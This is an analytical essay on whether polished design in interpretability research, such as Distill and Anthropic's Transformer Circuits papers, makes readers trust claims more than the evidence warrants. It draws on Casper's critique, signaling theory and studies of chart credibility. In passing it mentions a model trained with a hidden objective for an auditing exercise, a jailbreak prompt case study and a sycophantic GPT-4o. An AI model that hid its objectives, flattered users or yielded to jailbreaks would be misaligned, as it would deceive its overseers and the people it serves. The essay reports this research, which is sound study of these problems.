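Casper scored the paper by adding 1 − *p* for each predicted thing it did and subtracting *p* for each it didn't, where *p* was the predicted probability. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 and the seven misses subtracted 1.00 in total, giving a score of −0.74. This equals the three actual successes minus the expected number, 3.74, which is the sum of the probabilities. Casper wrote that the paper had underperformed expectations, but it fell short by less than one success. If the ten outcomes were independent, Casper's probabilities gave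 about a 43% chance of three or fewer successes.

The score is therefore weak evidence that the paper was a disappointment. The list is more useful, because it distinguishes showing that features look meaningful from showing that they perform a task better than the alternatives. Casper thought the paper had done only the first. The Manifold question, whether at least eight of the ten would happen within a year, resolved to "no", though eight was a very high bar.

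Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights", but his main complaint was that it relied on cherry-picked examples and "streetlight demos", a reference to the joke about a drunk who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Anthropic's team had found features that looked meaningful and then shown that changing them changed the model's behavior. In the comments, Casper described a harder test, in which researchers would start with a list of edits that someone else had published, try to make them using the autoencoder's features, and compare the results with those of other editing methods.

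Casper also thought the paper made overly general claims, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". It left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a neuron or feature seems to stand for a simple concept but doesn't. Casper wrote that peer review normally reduces such problems and that Anthropic does not take part in it. He was also uneasy about the publicity, including a *New York Times* article timed to match the release, and wondered whether "safety washing" explained the research agenda better than safety did.

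Casper's example of the harm was a false claim that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made in writing to the UK Parliament. The firm said that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes.

Several commenters thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for this. The paper had a section on how its authors could not properly evaluate their features, and Olah had told the *Times* that many challenges remained. One commenter thought the investors were simply lying. Casper agreed that Olah and colleagues do a good job of noting what remains to be done, but thought their more sweeping sentences had contributed to the misunderstanding.

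Both sides have a point because they are talking about different readers. Plainly stated limits are a good answer to a charge of dishonesty and protect careful readers, but they do much less for a policymaker who sees only a headline and one striking demonstration.

Another commenter pointed out that independent researchers could run many of the missing comparisons, but only Anthropic could test the method on a model of that size. It was reasonable for the team to run that test first. Casper also conceded that fair comparisons would be difficult because training a sparse autoencoder takes so much computing power.

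Another reply was that a team invites criticism when it hypes its results. In one small case from the comments, a reader looked through the examples the paper published for a feature about the dangers of advanced AI and found closely related text among the weakest activations, where it should have been rare.

Casper's statement about peer review was too broad, at least by the following year. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose co-authors include Casper and three Anthropic researchers, appeared in a refereed journal. But it surveys unsolved problems, so its acceptance doesn't mean that referees have examined the main results in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

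Referees would probably have noticed the missing literature, but they would have had more trouble detecting cherry-picking because they usually see only the examples in the submission. Researchers outside a journal can sometimes check more by running the method themselves, as the interpretability company Goodfire set out to do in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Testing a method on a mechanism that people already understand lets them see whether the method gets it wrong.

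### Images that feel like understanding

Two earlier critiques do mention visual appeal. In the fuller one, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn of the "seductive allure of visualization". They argue that a vivid graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand its subject, whether or not it depicts that subject accurately. They advise researchers to "question their 'wow'" and become more skeptical the more intuitive a result feels.

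The main example is saliency maps. A map that highlights the ears in a photograph of a cat suggests that the network recognizes cats by their ears. Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps in 2018 by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that explained how it classified images should have changed substantially. Many methods produced nearly the same map as before, and their output resembled that of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right regardless of what the network was doing.

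Leavitt and Morcos also cite experiments on whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. The maps didn't help in one experiment and helped only a little in another. This is good evidence that appealing images can stay in use in a field without conveying much about the model.

Their other case concerns single neurons that respond much more to one class of image than to others. To test whether such "cat neurons" are building blocks of the network, Leavitt and Morcos had trained networks with a penalty that discouraged this selectivity. The penalty mostly did not hurt performance, and some networks performed better.

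They show how to make the tempting idea testable. The claim that feature-selective neurons "are the foundation" of how a network functions is too vague to disprove. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but finding some doesn't show that they matter. A stronger prediction is that switching off neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. The strongest version adds a rival prediction, that switching off a pattern spread across many neurons will reduce accuracy more, so that an experiment can favor one account over the other.

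Leavitt and Morcos cite several of Olah's articles as examples of rich visualization, and include *Zoom In* (2020) among studies that make claims from visualization or qualitative properties alone. That seems harsh, since the paper also includes an experiment with hand-set weights.

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that producing an image of a network's internal state already involves interpretation. Before anyone can look at that state, researchers have to reduce its many dimensions to something they can draw, and add constraints that make the result easier to recognize. Visualization therefore both enables and hinders intuitive understanding, and Offert recommends against relying on a single image to represent a model's internal state.

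Neither critique is about production quality. A misleading saliency map would be just as misleading in a badly typeset PDF. Leavitt and Morcos also say that a neuron's apparent meaning can be as seductive as a picture, and a label like "sentiment neuron" needs no graphics. Their claim about the feeling of comprehension comes closer to supporting the case against polish, but they offer no experiment comparing readers who saw a striking graphic with readers who saw a dull one.

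### Plain papers can impress too

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) examined the conventional papers that Distill had wanted to improve on. One habit they criticized was "mathiness", the use of mathematics to impress readers or obscure a weak argument. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague advised adding more equations to a paper. The colleague didn't approve of the system, but knew that reviewers tend to take equations as a sign of technical depth, even when the equations are hard to decipher.

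Lipton and Steinhardt take an example from their own work, a paper by Steinhardt that discusses "staged strong Doeblin chains". The discussion had little to do with the algorithm the paper proposed, but might have made the work seem deeper. They also discuss the paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used method for training neural networks. The paper had strong experiments, but it also included a theorem about convex problems, which are simpler than the ones neural networks pose. The theorem was arguably unnecessary, and its proof later turned out to be wrong.

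Words can have the same effect. The paper that introduced batch normalization, another standard training technique, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". The paper never defined the term precisely enough to test this explanation. Later research cast doubt on the explanation, but other researchers repeated it as a well-known fact. Lipton and Steinhardt attribute this partly to the "trappings of a scientific paper" and the authors' presumed expertise.

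"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" suggests that reviewers ask themselves whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. A paper that presents one simple idea and reports two negative results should be rated above a paper that combines three ideas without showing which one worked, but reviewers often prefer the second because it looks like more effort.

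"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" also gives the case against its own standards. Strict requirements can delay original work, and the field may progress faster overall if papers are quicker and messier. It cites the 2012 image-recognition paper that helped set off the deep learning boom. That paper combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary, but the tests might not have been worth the delay.

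These examples support Olah and Jermyn's point that standard formats also signal credibility. They also make the earlier idea of comparing a website with a PDF of the same article harder to interpret. If readers believed both equally, design might have no effect, or both formats might impress them equally.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Recent critics have mostly repeated the demand for better tests. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) build directly on Leavitt and Morcos and argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think the field has improved because researchers now more often intervene on models instead of only describing them. But they find that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several features can seem to explain the same behavior.

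They illustrate the problem with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish using the masculine form. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates on these sentences might represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or "male", in which case it may not be. No number of examples from that data can show which. A researcher would need sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors, and a neat label on the neuron would conceal that need.

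The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) partly answers Casper. It argues that sparse autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody was looking for and less good at acting on concepts people already know, and it presents this distinction as a way to reconcile the positive and negative results. If that is right, several of Casper's ten predictions tested the method on the kind of task it does less well. The distinction also makes independent checks more important, because a reader has no prior knowledge against which to judge an unexpected concept.

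Neel Nanda acknowledges a similar problem at Google DeepMind in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda recalls spending the first half of 2024 trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" for sparse autoencoders without knowing whether the technique was useful, and learning little. The team made more progress once it began testing the technique on practical tasks.

Anthropic has run at least one test closer to what the critics wanted. Its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The organizers knew the right answer, so a team couldn't succeed just by telling a plausible story. But the teams combined sparse autoencoders with other methods, including questioning the model and searching its training data, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders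 contributed.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to six common objections, among them that models are too complex to understand and that the research hasn't improved them. He concedes most on safety, where he could not yet point to a success story. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to diagnose or fix it. None of the six objections concerns presentation. Since Potts was listing the doubts he heard most often, this suggests that design is not a main concern for most skeptics.

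### What the critics still have to show

These complaints amount to a case against polish only if polish makes readers believe a claim more strongly than the evidence warrants. Casper's commenters may well be right that people overrate Anthropic's papers, but the company's fame, its staff's posts and the newspaper coverage could all produce that effect even if the design had no influence.

If careful researchers tend to produce polished articles, readers should be somewhat more confident in polished work. Evidence that polish raises confidence therefore doesn't show that readers trust it too much. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones appear in polished articles. Polish should then multiply the odds that a claim is sound by 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, which would move a reader from 50% confidence to 60%. A reader who moves to 75% instead has put the odds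 at 3 to 1, twice as high as they should be. Nobody seems to have measured the real percentages for interpretability research.

A good experiment would use some claims that later research supported and some that it overturned. Researchers would randomly assign readers to a polished version, an ordinary PDF or plain text, with the same evidence and no authors' names, and ask how likely each claim is to be true. The critics would be right if polish raised belief in both kinds of claim about equally, and by more than the track record of polished articles could justify. They would be wrong if polish made no difference, or if it helped readers tell the two kinds apart, as we would expect if Olah and Carter are right about good explanation.

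## The case that polish shows resources more than quality

An elaborate web article may show only that its authors had the time, skills and colleagues to make one. In that case, its polish gives readers little evidence about whether the findings are sound. Economists have a theory about when a display that takes this much effort carries information.

### When a cost carries information

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how employers could tell productive workers from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce goods worth 1 and others goods worth 2. Employers can't see the difference, but they can see how much education each person has. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and misery as well as money.

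Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than the 1 paid without education if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. So if the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet it, and employers find that their assumption was right. Education is then a costly signal, which carries information because it costs more to send when the underlying quality is low.

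If education cost both groups of workers the same, any requirement worth meeting for one group would be worth meeting for the other, so even expensive education wouldn't help employers tell them apart. Spence showed that a useless requirement can still persist. Suppose there are equal numbers of both kinds of worker, and employers pay the average value, 1.5, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and only 1 to anyone without. Even if that education costs every worker 0.4, those who get it end up with 1.1, so everyone does. Employers learn nothing from it, and they never meet an uneducated worker who might change their minds.

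To apply this to polish, we need a reason why polishing an unsound result would take authors more effort or money, or benefit them less. *Honest signaling in academic publishing* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2021) offers both kinds of reason, though it studies how scientists choose journals. It suggests that weak work may be harder to present as compelling, which matches Spence's condition directly. It also shows that even when good and weak papers require the same effort or money, this requirement can separate them if authors gain less from the weak ones.

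In their model, submitting to a high-ranking journal costs *C*, and publishing there is worth *B*, compared with *b* in a lesser journal. The high-ranking journal accepts good papers with probability *P*<sub>h</sub> and weak ones with probability *P*<sub>l</sub>. Scientists send it only their good papers when

*P*<sub>h</sub>(*B* − *b*) > *C* > *P*<sub>l</sub>(*B* − *b*).

For instance, if the better journal is worth 10 extra units and accepts 60% of good papers and 20% of weak ones, any submission cost between 2 and 6 units will deter weak papers but not good ones. If the journal accepts both at the same rate, any cost that deters weak papers will also deter good ones.

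Hours of design work could serve as *C*. Distill's referees could reject an unsound article after its authors had put in those hours. Nobody outside Anthropic can reject a Transformer Circuits Thread paper, so any penalty can only come later, when other researchers find the mistake and the authors' reputation suffers. That may still be a real deterrent, since well-known papers attract more checking, but it will be weaker for results on large commercial models that outsiders can't examine.

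The model also assumes that scientists know which of their papers are good, and Tiokhin and colleagues say that later versions should allow for authors who misjudge their own work. Such misjudgment may be the usual source of error in interpretability, if Olah and Jermyn are right about how easily researchers fool themselves with qualitative results. A team that sincerely believes a mistaken result will polish it as willingly as a correct one, so the polish shows only that the team was confident, which readers probably assumed already.

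### The same polish from different teams

How much a reader should learn from polish depends on who produced it. The percentages in this table are invented, and in each row the reader initially gives a result a 50% chance of being sound.

| Authors | Sound results they polish | Unsound results they polish | Chance that a polished result is sound | Chance that a plain result is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
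| A team that polishes selectively | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| A well-funded team that polishes almost everything | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Independent researchers | 5% | 1% | 83% | 49% |

The selective team is three times as likely to polish a sound result as an unsound one, so polish raises the odds that a result is sound from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. The well-funded team polishes 90% of its sound results and 80% of its unsound ones, so polish barely changes the odds. A plain article from that team would be more informative, because the team leaves 20% of its unsound results plain and only 10% of its sound ones.

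Independent researchers almost never polish anything, so the reader should expect a plain article from them whether the work is good or bad. The odds that the work is good become 95 to 99, a probability of 49%. If the reader is used to the selective team and applies its rates to everyone, the probability for the same article falls to 33%, so the independent researcher loses 16 percentage points for lacking a designer.

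Suppose that the well-funded team and the independents each produce 200 results, and that half of each group's results are sound. The team polishes 170 (90 sound and 80 unsound) and the independents polish six (five sound and one unsound). A reader who picks one of these 176 polished articles at random has a 97% chance of picking one by the well-funded team, but only a 54% chance of picking a sound one. In this example, a reader can reliably infer from polish that the authors are well funded, but not that they are right.

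Well-funded and poorly funded teams probably aren't equally reliable. Besides design, money buys computing power, repeat experiments and colleagues who will read a draft, so well-funded teams may be right more often. Polish could therefore be indirect evidence of quality, because it suggests resources. But a team's affiliation is already printed at the top of the article, and readers who have taken it into account shouldn't count the same advantage again because the diagrams are beautiful.

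Spence's model also shows a risk in judging people by their group. Employers in the model can see fixed attributes, such as sex, as well as education. Spence showed that even if men and women had the same mix of abilities and the same costs of education, they could face different education requirements. Employers might pay the higher wage to men with 1.1 units of education and to women with 1.9. A productive man would then keep 1.45 after costs and a productive woman 1.05. Employers would see no reason to change either rule, because both would correctly identify productive workers. In the same way, readers might expect more from an unknown researcher than from a famous lab before believing either. Nobody has shown that this happens in interpretability, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about adjusting for who the authors are.

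### What a Distill article cost

The real percentages are unknown, but there is decent evidence about the cost of polish, mostly from people who paid it.

Distill told prospective authors that writing and illustrating an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours and typically required at least one collaborator who was very enthusiastic about explaining things. Olah, writing as colah, said most posts on an earlier personal blog took between 50 and 200 hours. Those posts had set a standard that made it hard to publish a passing thought without a huge amount of work.

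Editors also spent 50 or more hours on some early articles, working on the diagrams, writing style and overall shape of the explanation. Distill compared this to writing a short article of one's own, except that nobody saw the work. The editors were unpaid and had other jobs. They did less of this editing over the years, but each article still needed significant work, and several editors burned out.

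They blamed the burnout partly on conflicting goals, such as mentoring authors they might later have to reject. Their standards were also impossible to meet, which left them with "a constant sense that we were falling short". They had hoped to offer quick reviews with editors closely involved, but by 2021 their reviews had become slow, much like an ordinary journal's.

This editorial help probably weakened the link between polish and money. At least in the early years, an author with a good idea and no designer could get design help from Distill's editors. The editors chose which submissions deserved their time, so a polished article also reflected the judgment of someone outside the team. Authors who publish on their own websites have to find design skills themselves.

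In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay about why Distill was hard to sustain, Oderinwale (2025) writes that each article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. Individual researchers often lack the time and engineering support for this kind of work. Oderinwale writes as an outsider, and the description is slightly too simple, since one person could sometimes do all three jobs.

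Andreas Madsen was a freelance engineer who did paid work for some months of the year and spent the rest on volunteer research with a university. He described writing for Distill in *Visualizing and understanding RNNs*, an episode of the podcast Practical AI. His article compared LSTMs and GRUs, two components that help a network remember earlier text. The two scored almost the same on an autocomplete task, but readers who hovered over a character in his display could see that the GRU relied more on earlier words and the LSTM more on the last few characters.

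Madsen programmed the graphics himself. He had done a lot of web development before taking a five-year degree in mathematical engineering, which makes him a good example of the rare mix of skills the editors had in mind. He praised the editors' feedback but told other authors not to expect anyone to make their visualizations for them. The article came out about eight months after he finished writing it, and months could go by without any news. Madsen wasn't worried that someone would publish the same idea first, because so few people worked on visualization. Such a delay might do much more harm to a doctoral student who needs publications to get a job.

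Sam Greydanus, in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, estimated that a Distill article took about twice as long as a conference paper, and suggested that authors allow about twice as long for review. Greydanus drew the diagrams in Illustrator and coded the demonstrations in JavaScript, and the editors spent a lot of time teaching the necessary skills. Greydanus warmly recommended the experience and later helped draft the statement announcing Distill's hiatus.

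These accounts are biased because they come from people who finished their articles. Researchers who looked at Distill, estimated the hours and wrote an ordinary PDF left no comparable record. The accounts therefore show that a determined individual could produce this kind of article, but not how many good results were published as ordinary PDFs because the researchers lacked the time.

### Specialists on the payroll

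Two days after Distill launched, Mullenbach (2017), in *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, predicted that companies would have an advantage over universities in explaining and visualizing research. Companies could already buy more computing power, and they would also be more likely to hire people just for this work. Mullenbach, who was new to the field and liked the idea of the journal, pointed out that better software wouldn't remove the work of thinking up a good analogy.

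Anthropic's interpretability team fits the prediction quite well. In the Latent Space interview, Ameisen called the 2025 attribution-graph papers "a big production". The visualization specialists who built the team's drawing tools could also make figures like those in the papers, and Olah and several colleagues had published in this style for years and knew what tended to work.

One of the interviewers guessed that another team would need about a month and some expert web programmers to do the same. Ameisen thought these papers were a poor guide to the usual effort, because the team had released a giant methods paper and ten case studies at once. A later update to one of the case studies, about a prompt that tricks the model into giving forbidden instructions, took perhaps a few days for both the experiment and the diagram. Ameisen hadn't worked on that update and offered the figure cautiously.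 The update was quick because the team had already built the infrastructure.

Specialists and tools are expensive to acquire, but once a team has them, each additional polished figure takes little extra money or effort, whether or not the result is sound. As figures become easier to produce, authors have less reason to reserve polish for results that deserve it. Tiokhin and colleagues make a related prediction that, other things being equal, scientists with big budgets should be more willing to submit weak papers to journals, because they can easily pay submission fees and hand the tedious work to junior colleagues.

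But unlike the well-funded team in the table, which polishes almost everything, Anthropic's team publishes many deliberately rough updates. By Ameisen's account, it also drew the final figures for the 2025 papers only after checking the results. Both practices should make its polish more informative, because a reader who sees a fully polished paper can infer that the team takes the result seriously.

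Polish may show that a team takes a result seriously, but how much that tells a reader about quality depends on how often the team is wrong about such results and how many it looked at before choosing. Outsiders rarely learn either number. Lindsey and colleagues disclosed a success rate of about a quarter, which probably helps a reader more than any inference from the typography.

### Effort that catches mistakes

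The argument so far assumes that polish takes effort but doesn't improve the research, just as Spence assumed that education takes effort but doesn't make workers more productive. Olah and Carter would reject that assumption about polish. If explaining a result carefully tends to expose errors, the hours spent explaining it are a form of checking, and an article that took 100 hours is more likely to be right than one that took ten.

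Greydanus's experience supports them to some extent. To write the article, Greydanus went back to a textbook and a lecture course, worked at a whiteboard, and a couple of times deleted the whole draft and started again. The process was often frustrating, but Greydanus promised future authors that it "will make you a better researcher". Madsen's display also had some scientific value, because it showed a difference between two networks that was not visible in their scores.

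Spence allowed that education might make workers more productive, and noted that if it did so at a low enough cost, everyone would invest in it and it might stop working as a signal. Similarly, if everyone in a research field polished their articles and the polishing made the articles better, readers couldn't use polish to choose between them but could trust all of them a bit more.

This could make polish a sign of quality even for a team that polishes everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team has 100 results, half of them sound, and that writing them up properly exposes a fifth of the unsound ones, which the team drops. That leaves 50 sound results and 40 unsound ones, so a published result has a 56% chance of being sound. The gain comes entirely from the mistakes the team caught, and would be just as large if it published the remaining results in plain text.

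I think the reply is right about only some of the hours spent on polish. Rebuilding an argument from scratch can easily reveal that it doesn't work, but choosing colors and making a figure resize properly on a phone almost never will. Readers can't tell from the finished page how a team divided its time, and well-staffed teams are the ones that can add design work without doing more to rebuild the argument. It helps that Anthropic's researchers build their own diagrams with the specialists' tools, since the person who ran the experiment still has to decide what connects to what.

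A lone researcher with 100 spare hours could spend them building an interactive explanation, or running control experiments and testing a second model. Building the explanation would expose some errors, but experiments designed to find errors would probably expose more. A plain article with more tests may therefore be the more careful choice for that researcher, whereas a large team can often build the explanation and run the tests.

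### Plain work from outsiders

The imbalance is particularly awkward in interpretability because the research itself can cost little. Ameisen told Latent Space that many published papers study open models, some of which run on an ordinary laptop, and that the field is young enough for newcomers to learn its main concepts fairly quickly. If someone can do useful experiments alone but needs a web developer to present them in the house style, there should be plenty of sound work that looks plain.

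Ameisen advised outsiders to skip the polished, interactive presentation. The team had publicly released its plainer working interface, and outsiders could publish the graphs it produced. Greydanus likewise told authors that even Distill didn't require fancy diagrams, and that some of its strong articles had none.

This seems correct as advice about research, but it may not be safe advice for outsiders who want to be believed. Outsiders who follow it save weeks of work but give up whatever advantage the finished style has with readers. If the style only draws in more readers, as Ameisen argued it does, they lose part of their audience. If readers also find a claim more believable when it looks expensive, outsiders with plain graphs lose credibility too, however good their evidence is.

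## Does attractive design make readers trust a claim?

Whether outsiders lose credibility by publishing plain graphs depends on how readers react to appearance. Nobody seems to have tested how appearance affects readers' trust in interpretability articles. Psychologists and visualization researchers have tested this with ordinary charts and news stories, and their results are mixed.

### Beautiful graphs

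Lin and Thornton found in *Fooled by beautiful data* (2021) that people trust a graph more when they think it is beautiful. According to *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, a Notes on Persuasion newsletter item that quotes the paper at length, their first three studies were correlational and used 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news reports and 439 from social media. Participants rated each graph's beauty and how much they trusted it, and the two ratings rose together in all three collections. Participants liked vibrant colors best and thought graphs in black, white and red were the least beautiful.

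A correlation could arise because careful people make graphs that are both better-looking and more accurate. In a fourth study, Lin and Thornton therefore varied both how beautiful the graphs were and whether they were misleading. A graph's beauty affected how much people trusted it, but whether it was misleading did not. Lin and Thornton describe their effects as large.

Participants also judged the maker of a more beautiful graph to be more competent. Once Lin and Thornton accounted for that judgment, beauty had no significant remaining effect on trust. Beauty could plausibly increase trust by making the maker seem competent, but they measured perceived competence instead of manipulating it, and someone who trusts a graph for another reason may also decide that its maker is competent.

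If the explanation is right, attractive design should matter most when readers know nothing else about the author. A Transformer Circuits Thread paper carries Anthropic's name, which gives readers another reason to think its authors are competent. An unknown researcher may lose more of readers' trust by publishing a plain article.

The result on misleadingness is more worrying, but participants may not have noticed that a graph was misleading, and so had no reason to distrust it. Readers of an interpretability article face a similar problem, because a diagram doesn't show how many failed examples the authors left out. But the article also has text, which can report controls and failures, so its readers have much more to judge by than a graph alone.

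The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. In 2025, Thornton's CV and the publication list of the UCSD Impact Lab, where Lin works, still described it as a preprint.

### Guessing who made a chart

If people infer competence from a graph's appearance, they may infer other things about its maker too. In *Visualization Vibes*, Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Tumblr users about a series of charts. The researchers made the text on some charts unreadable, so participants could judge only the design. Participants still guessed the maker's age, politics, profession and software, and used those guesses to decide whether to trust the chart. One said a chart had "hardcore Microsoft Office vibes" and concluded that a bureaucrat had made it. Another thought a chart's maker seemed naive about how to spin data and so probably had better intentions.

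Arvind Satyanarayan, a former editor-in-chief of Distill, is a co-author. According to MIT's *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data*, the project began with charts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Citizen scientists had used official data to make their own visualizations, which challenged the findings of mainstream science.

The same four researchers followed the interviews with surveys of 78 Tumblr users and 240 adults in the United States, reported in *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (Fox, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2025). They showed each person five charts with placeholder text. Participants rated how attractive each chart was and how trustworthy its maker seemed, and judged whether the maker was skilled with data, shared their values, and wanted to inform or persuade.

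Attractiveness alone explained 12% of the variation in trust, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.35. A model that added the other three judgments (the maker's perceived intent, skill, and shared values) explained 51%. In that model, intent contributed 38% and attractiveness 13%. These two figures are not shares of the 51%, although they add up to it, because the model includes two other judgments and all four overlap.

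In the earlier interviews, some people distrusted certain charts because they thought anything so well designed must be an advertisement. They trusted some uglier charts more because they thought scientists had made them. The surveys partly support this, since people put more trust in makers who seemed to want to inform them. But attractiveness made a bigger difference to trust when people thought the maker wanted to persuade them. On average, suspicion about a maker's motives did not cancel the benefit of an attractive chart.

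These surveys are weaker evidence about cause than Lin and Thornton's fourth study, because Fox and colleagues didn't make any chart more or less attractive. Each participant also gave all their ratings of a chart in one sitting, so a generally good or bad impression could have pushed those ratings in the same direction. With the text hidden, participants judged a person they had imagined and had no claim to believe or reject.

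Readers of the Transformer Circuits Thread probably also differ in how they see it. One may see the work of careful scientists, and another a company promoting its product. If polish makes the first reader more trusting and the second more suspicious, the two effects could cancel out in an average across readers.

### When plain charts win

Many people trust plain charts more than decorated ones. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed 148 people in the United States pairs of bar charts of the same data. Each pair had a plain chart and either a cartoon chart, with hand-drawn bars and lettering, or an image-style chart, with bars made from pictures of real objects.

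Participants rated how credible they found each chart's message on a scale from 1 to 7. Plain charts averaged 5.04, image-style charts 4.88 and cartoons 3.76. When participants had to pick the more credible chart of a pair, they strongly preferred plain charts to cartoons (odds ratio about 15, confidence interval about 6 to 40) but had no reliable preference between plain and image-style charts.

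In a second experiment, 160 people ranked six designs of the same chart from least to most credible, and did this for four topics. The designs included pairs that differed in only one respect, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each element:

- Using color instead of grayscale raised a chart by about one place.
- Hand-drawn lettering lowered it by about 2.75 places.
- Cartoon bars lowered it by about one place.
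- Bars made from pictures also lowered it, on most topics.

The paper's abstract lists image-style bars among the elements that enhanced credibility, but plain bars did slightly better on average in both experiments.

Song and colleagues suggest that decades of software defaults have taught people to associate standard typefaces and muted colors with scientific detachment. They don't conclude that plain charts are neutral. This association among readers gives some support to Olah and Jermyn's point about standard formats.

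A few participants instead trusted a chart more because its maker had obviously worked hard on it. One gave this reason for finding an image-style chart credible: "Someone was paid to make this aesthetically pleasing." They treated polish as a costly signal, but they had no way of knowing whether decorating a chart takes less money or effort when the data behind it is good. The general preference for plainness was also not universal, since 22 of the 160 people in the second experiment ranked plain charts as the least credible.

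Neither experiment tested a style quite like that of Distill or the Transformer Circuits Thread. Their careful typography and orderly diagrams are much closer to the colored plain chart that did well than to the cartoon. I guess that the advantage of this style, if it has one, comes from looking both professional and scientific, and that more decoration would start to reduce it.

Simplicity may matter as well. *Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) analyzed responses from 543 people, each of whom saw one bar or line chart that was simple, moderately complex or complex. Half the versions were about Covid vaccines. The others used the same numbers but had labels about crop diseases in Croatia, to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the data.

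People trusted the underlying data less as the charts became more complex. They also trusted the visualization less, but only for line charts. Simple charts were easier to understand, and people tended to trust charts they found easy to understand. Participants who saw complex charts were also less likely to agree that the chart clearly displayed its source, although all the charts displayed it equally. The researchers suspect that people overlooked it. A participant's general trust in science had a larger effect than complexity did.

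Elhamdadi and colleagues found that people's ratings of a chart from "ugly" to "pretty" did not predict how much they trusted it. Liking the chart did predict trust, about as strongly as believing that it included all the important elements of the data. This does not necessarily contradict Lin and Thornton, because the analysis considered prettiness and liking together. If people trust pretty charts because they like them, the effect would show up under liking, and prettiness would not predict trust separately.

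The complex charts showed six categories of data instead of two, so the experiment did not test decoration alone. But if readers of attribution graphs react as these participants did, they will trust Ameisen and colleagues' tidy diagrams more than the tangled graphs behind them, even though the graphs leave less out.

There is less evidence about interactivity. Song and colleagues cite two earlier studies of news articles. In one, a static chart made an article more credible than having no chart. In the other, interactive charts made people more engaged but did not significantly change how credible they found the article. Every chart in the Elhamdadi experiment was interactive, so it can't show whether interactivity made a difference.

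### Brain scans and trivial graphs

Some well-known effects of appearance on belief have almost disappeared in larger experiments. In the best-known case, McCabe and Castel reported in *Seeing is believing* (2008) that people rated the scientific reasoning in articles about the brain more highly when a brain image accompanied the text. Bar graphs and other images did not have the same effect. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, 156 college students in the first of three experiments each read three articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no illustration.

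The third experiment had the largest effect. Participants read a BBC news article about using brain scans as a lie detector and rated their agreement with its conclusion from 1 to 4. Agreement was 0.26 points higher among those who also saw a brain image.

In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) hoped to build on this finding but had trouble reproducing it, so they ran ten experiments with the same article and 1,971 participants. When they combined their results with the original data, the effect shrank to 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), or about 2.4% of the length of the scale, compared with 8.7% in the original experiment.

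The separate results of these experiments show how easily a small one can mislead. The experiment with 68 members of the public found an effect of 0.32 points, larger than the original, while the one with 368 online participants found an effect of −0.05. If a journal had published only the first, readers would have thought the brain-image effect had passed an independent test.

Michael and colleagues then wondered whether the public had become more skeptical of neuroscience in general. They ran five replications of a different 2008 experiment, in which Weisberg and colleagues had found that bad explanations of psychological phenomena seemed more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. This effect replicated. Across the original study and the replications (797 participants in total), the neuroscience wording raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence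 interval 0.23 to 0.57).

So irrelevant words impressed people, but adding an irrelevant picture had little effect. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the news article was already full of neuroscience without the picture. Still, the result fits Leavitt and Morcos's warning that a neuron's apparent meaning can be as seductive as an image. Interpretability researchers should perhaps worry at least as much about their feature labels as about their diagrams.

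Interpretability diagrams might persuade people more than brain scans do. Michael and colleagues speculate that an image of activity in the frontal lobes is no more helpful to most people than an ink blot, because they can't connect it to anything they know. Pictures that connect with what people know can make an idea come to mind more easily, and people tend to take that ease as a sign of truth. An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" makes sense immediately to anyone who knows where Dallas is. The failure of the brain-image effect therefore doesn't show that a readable attribution graph would have no effect.

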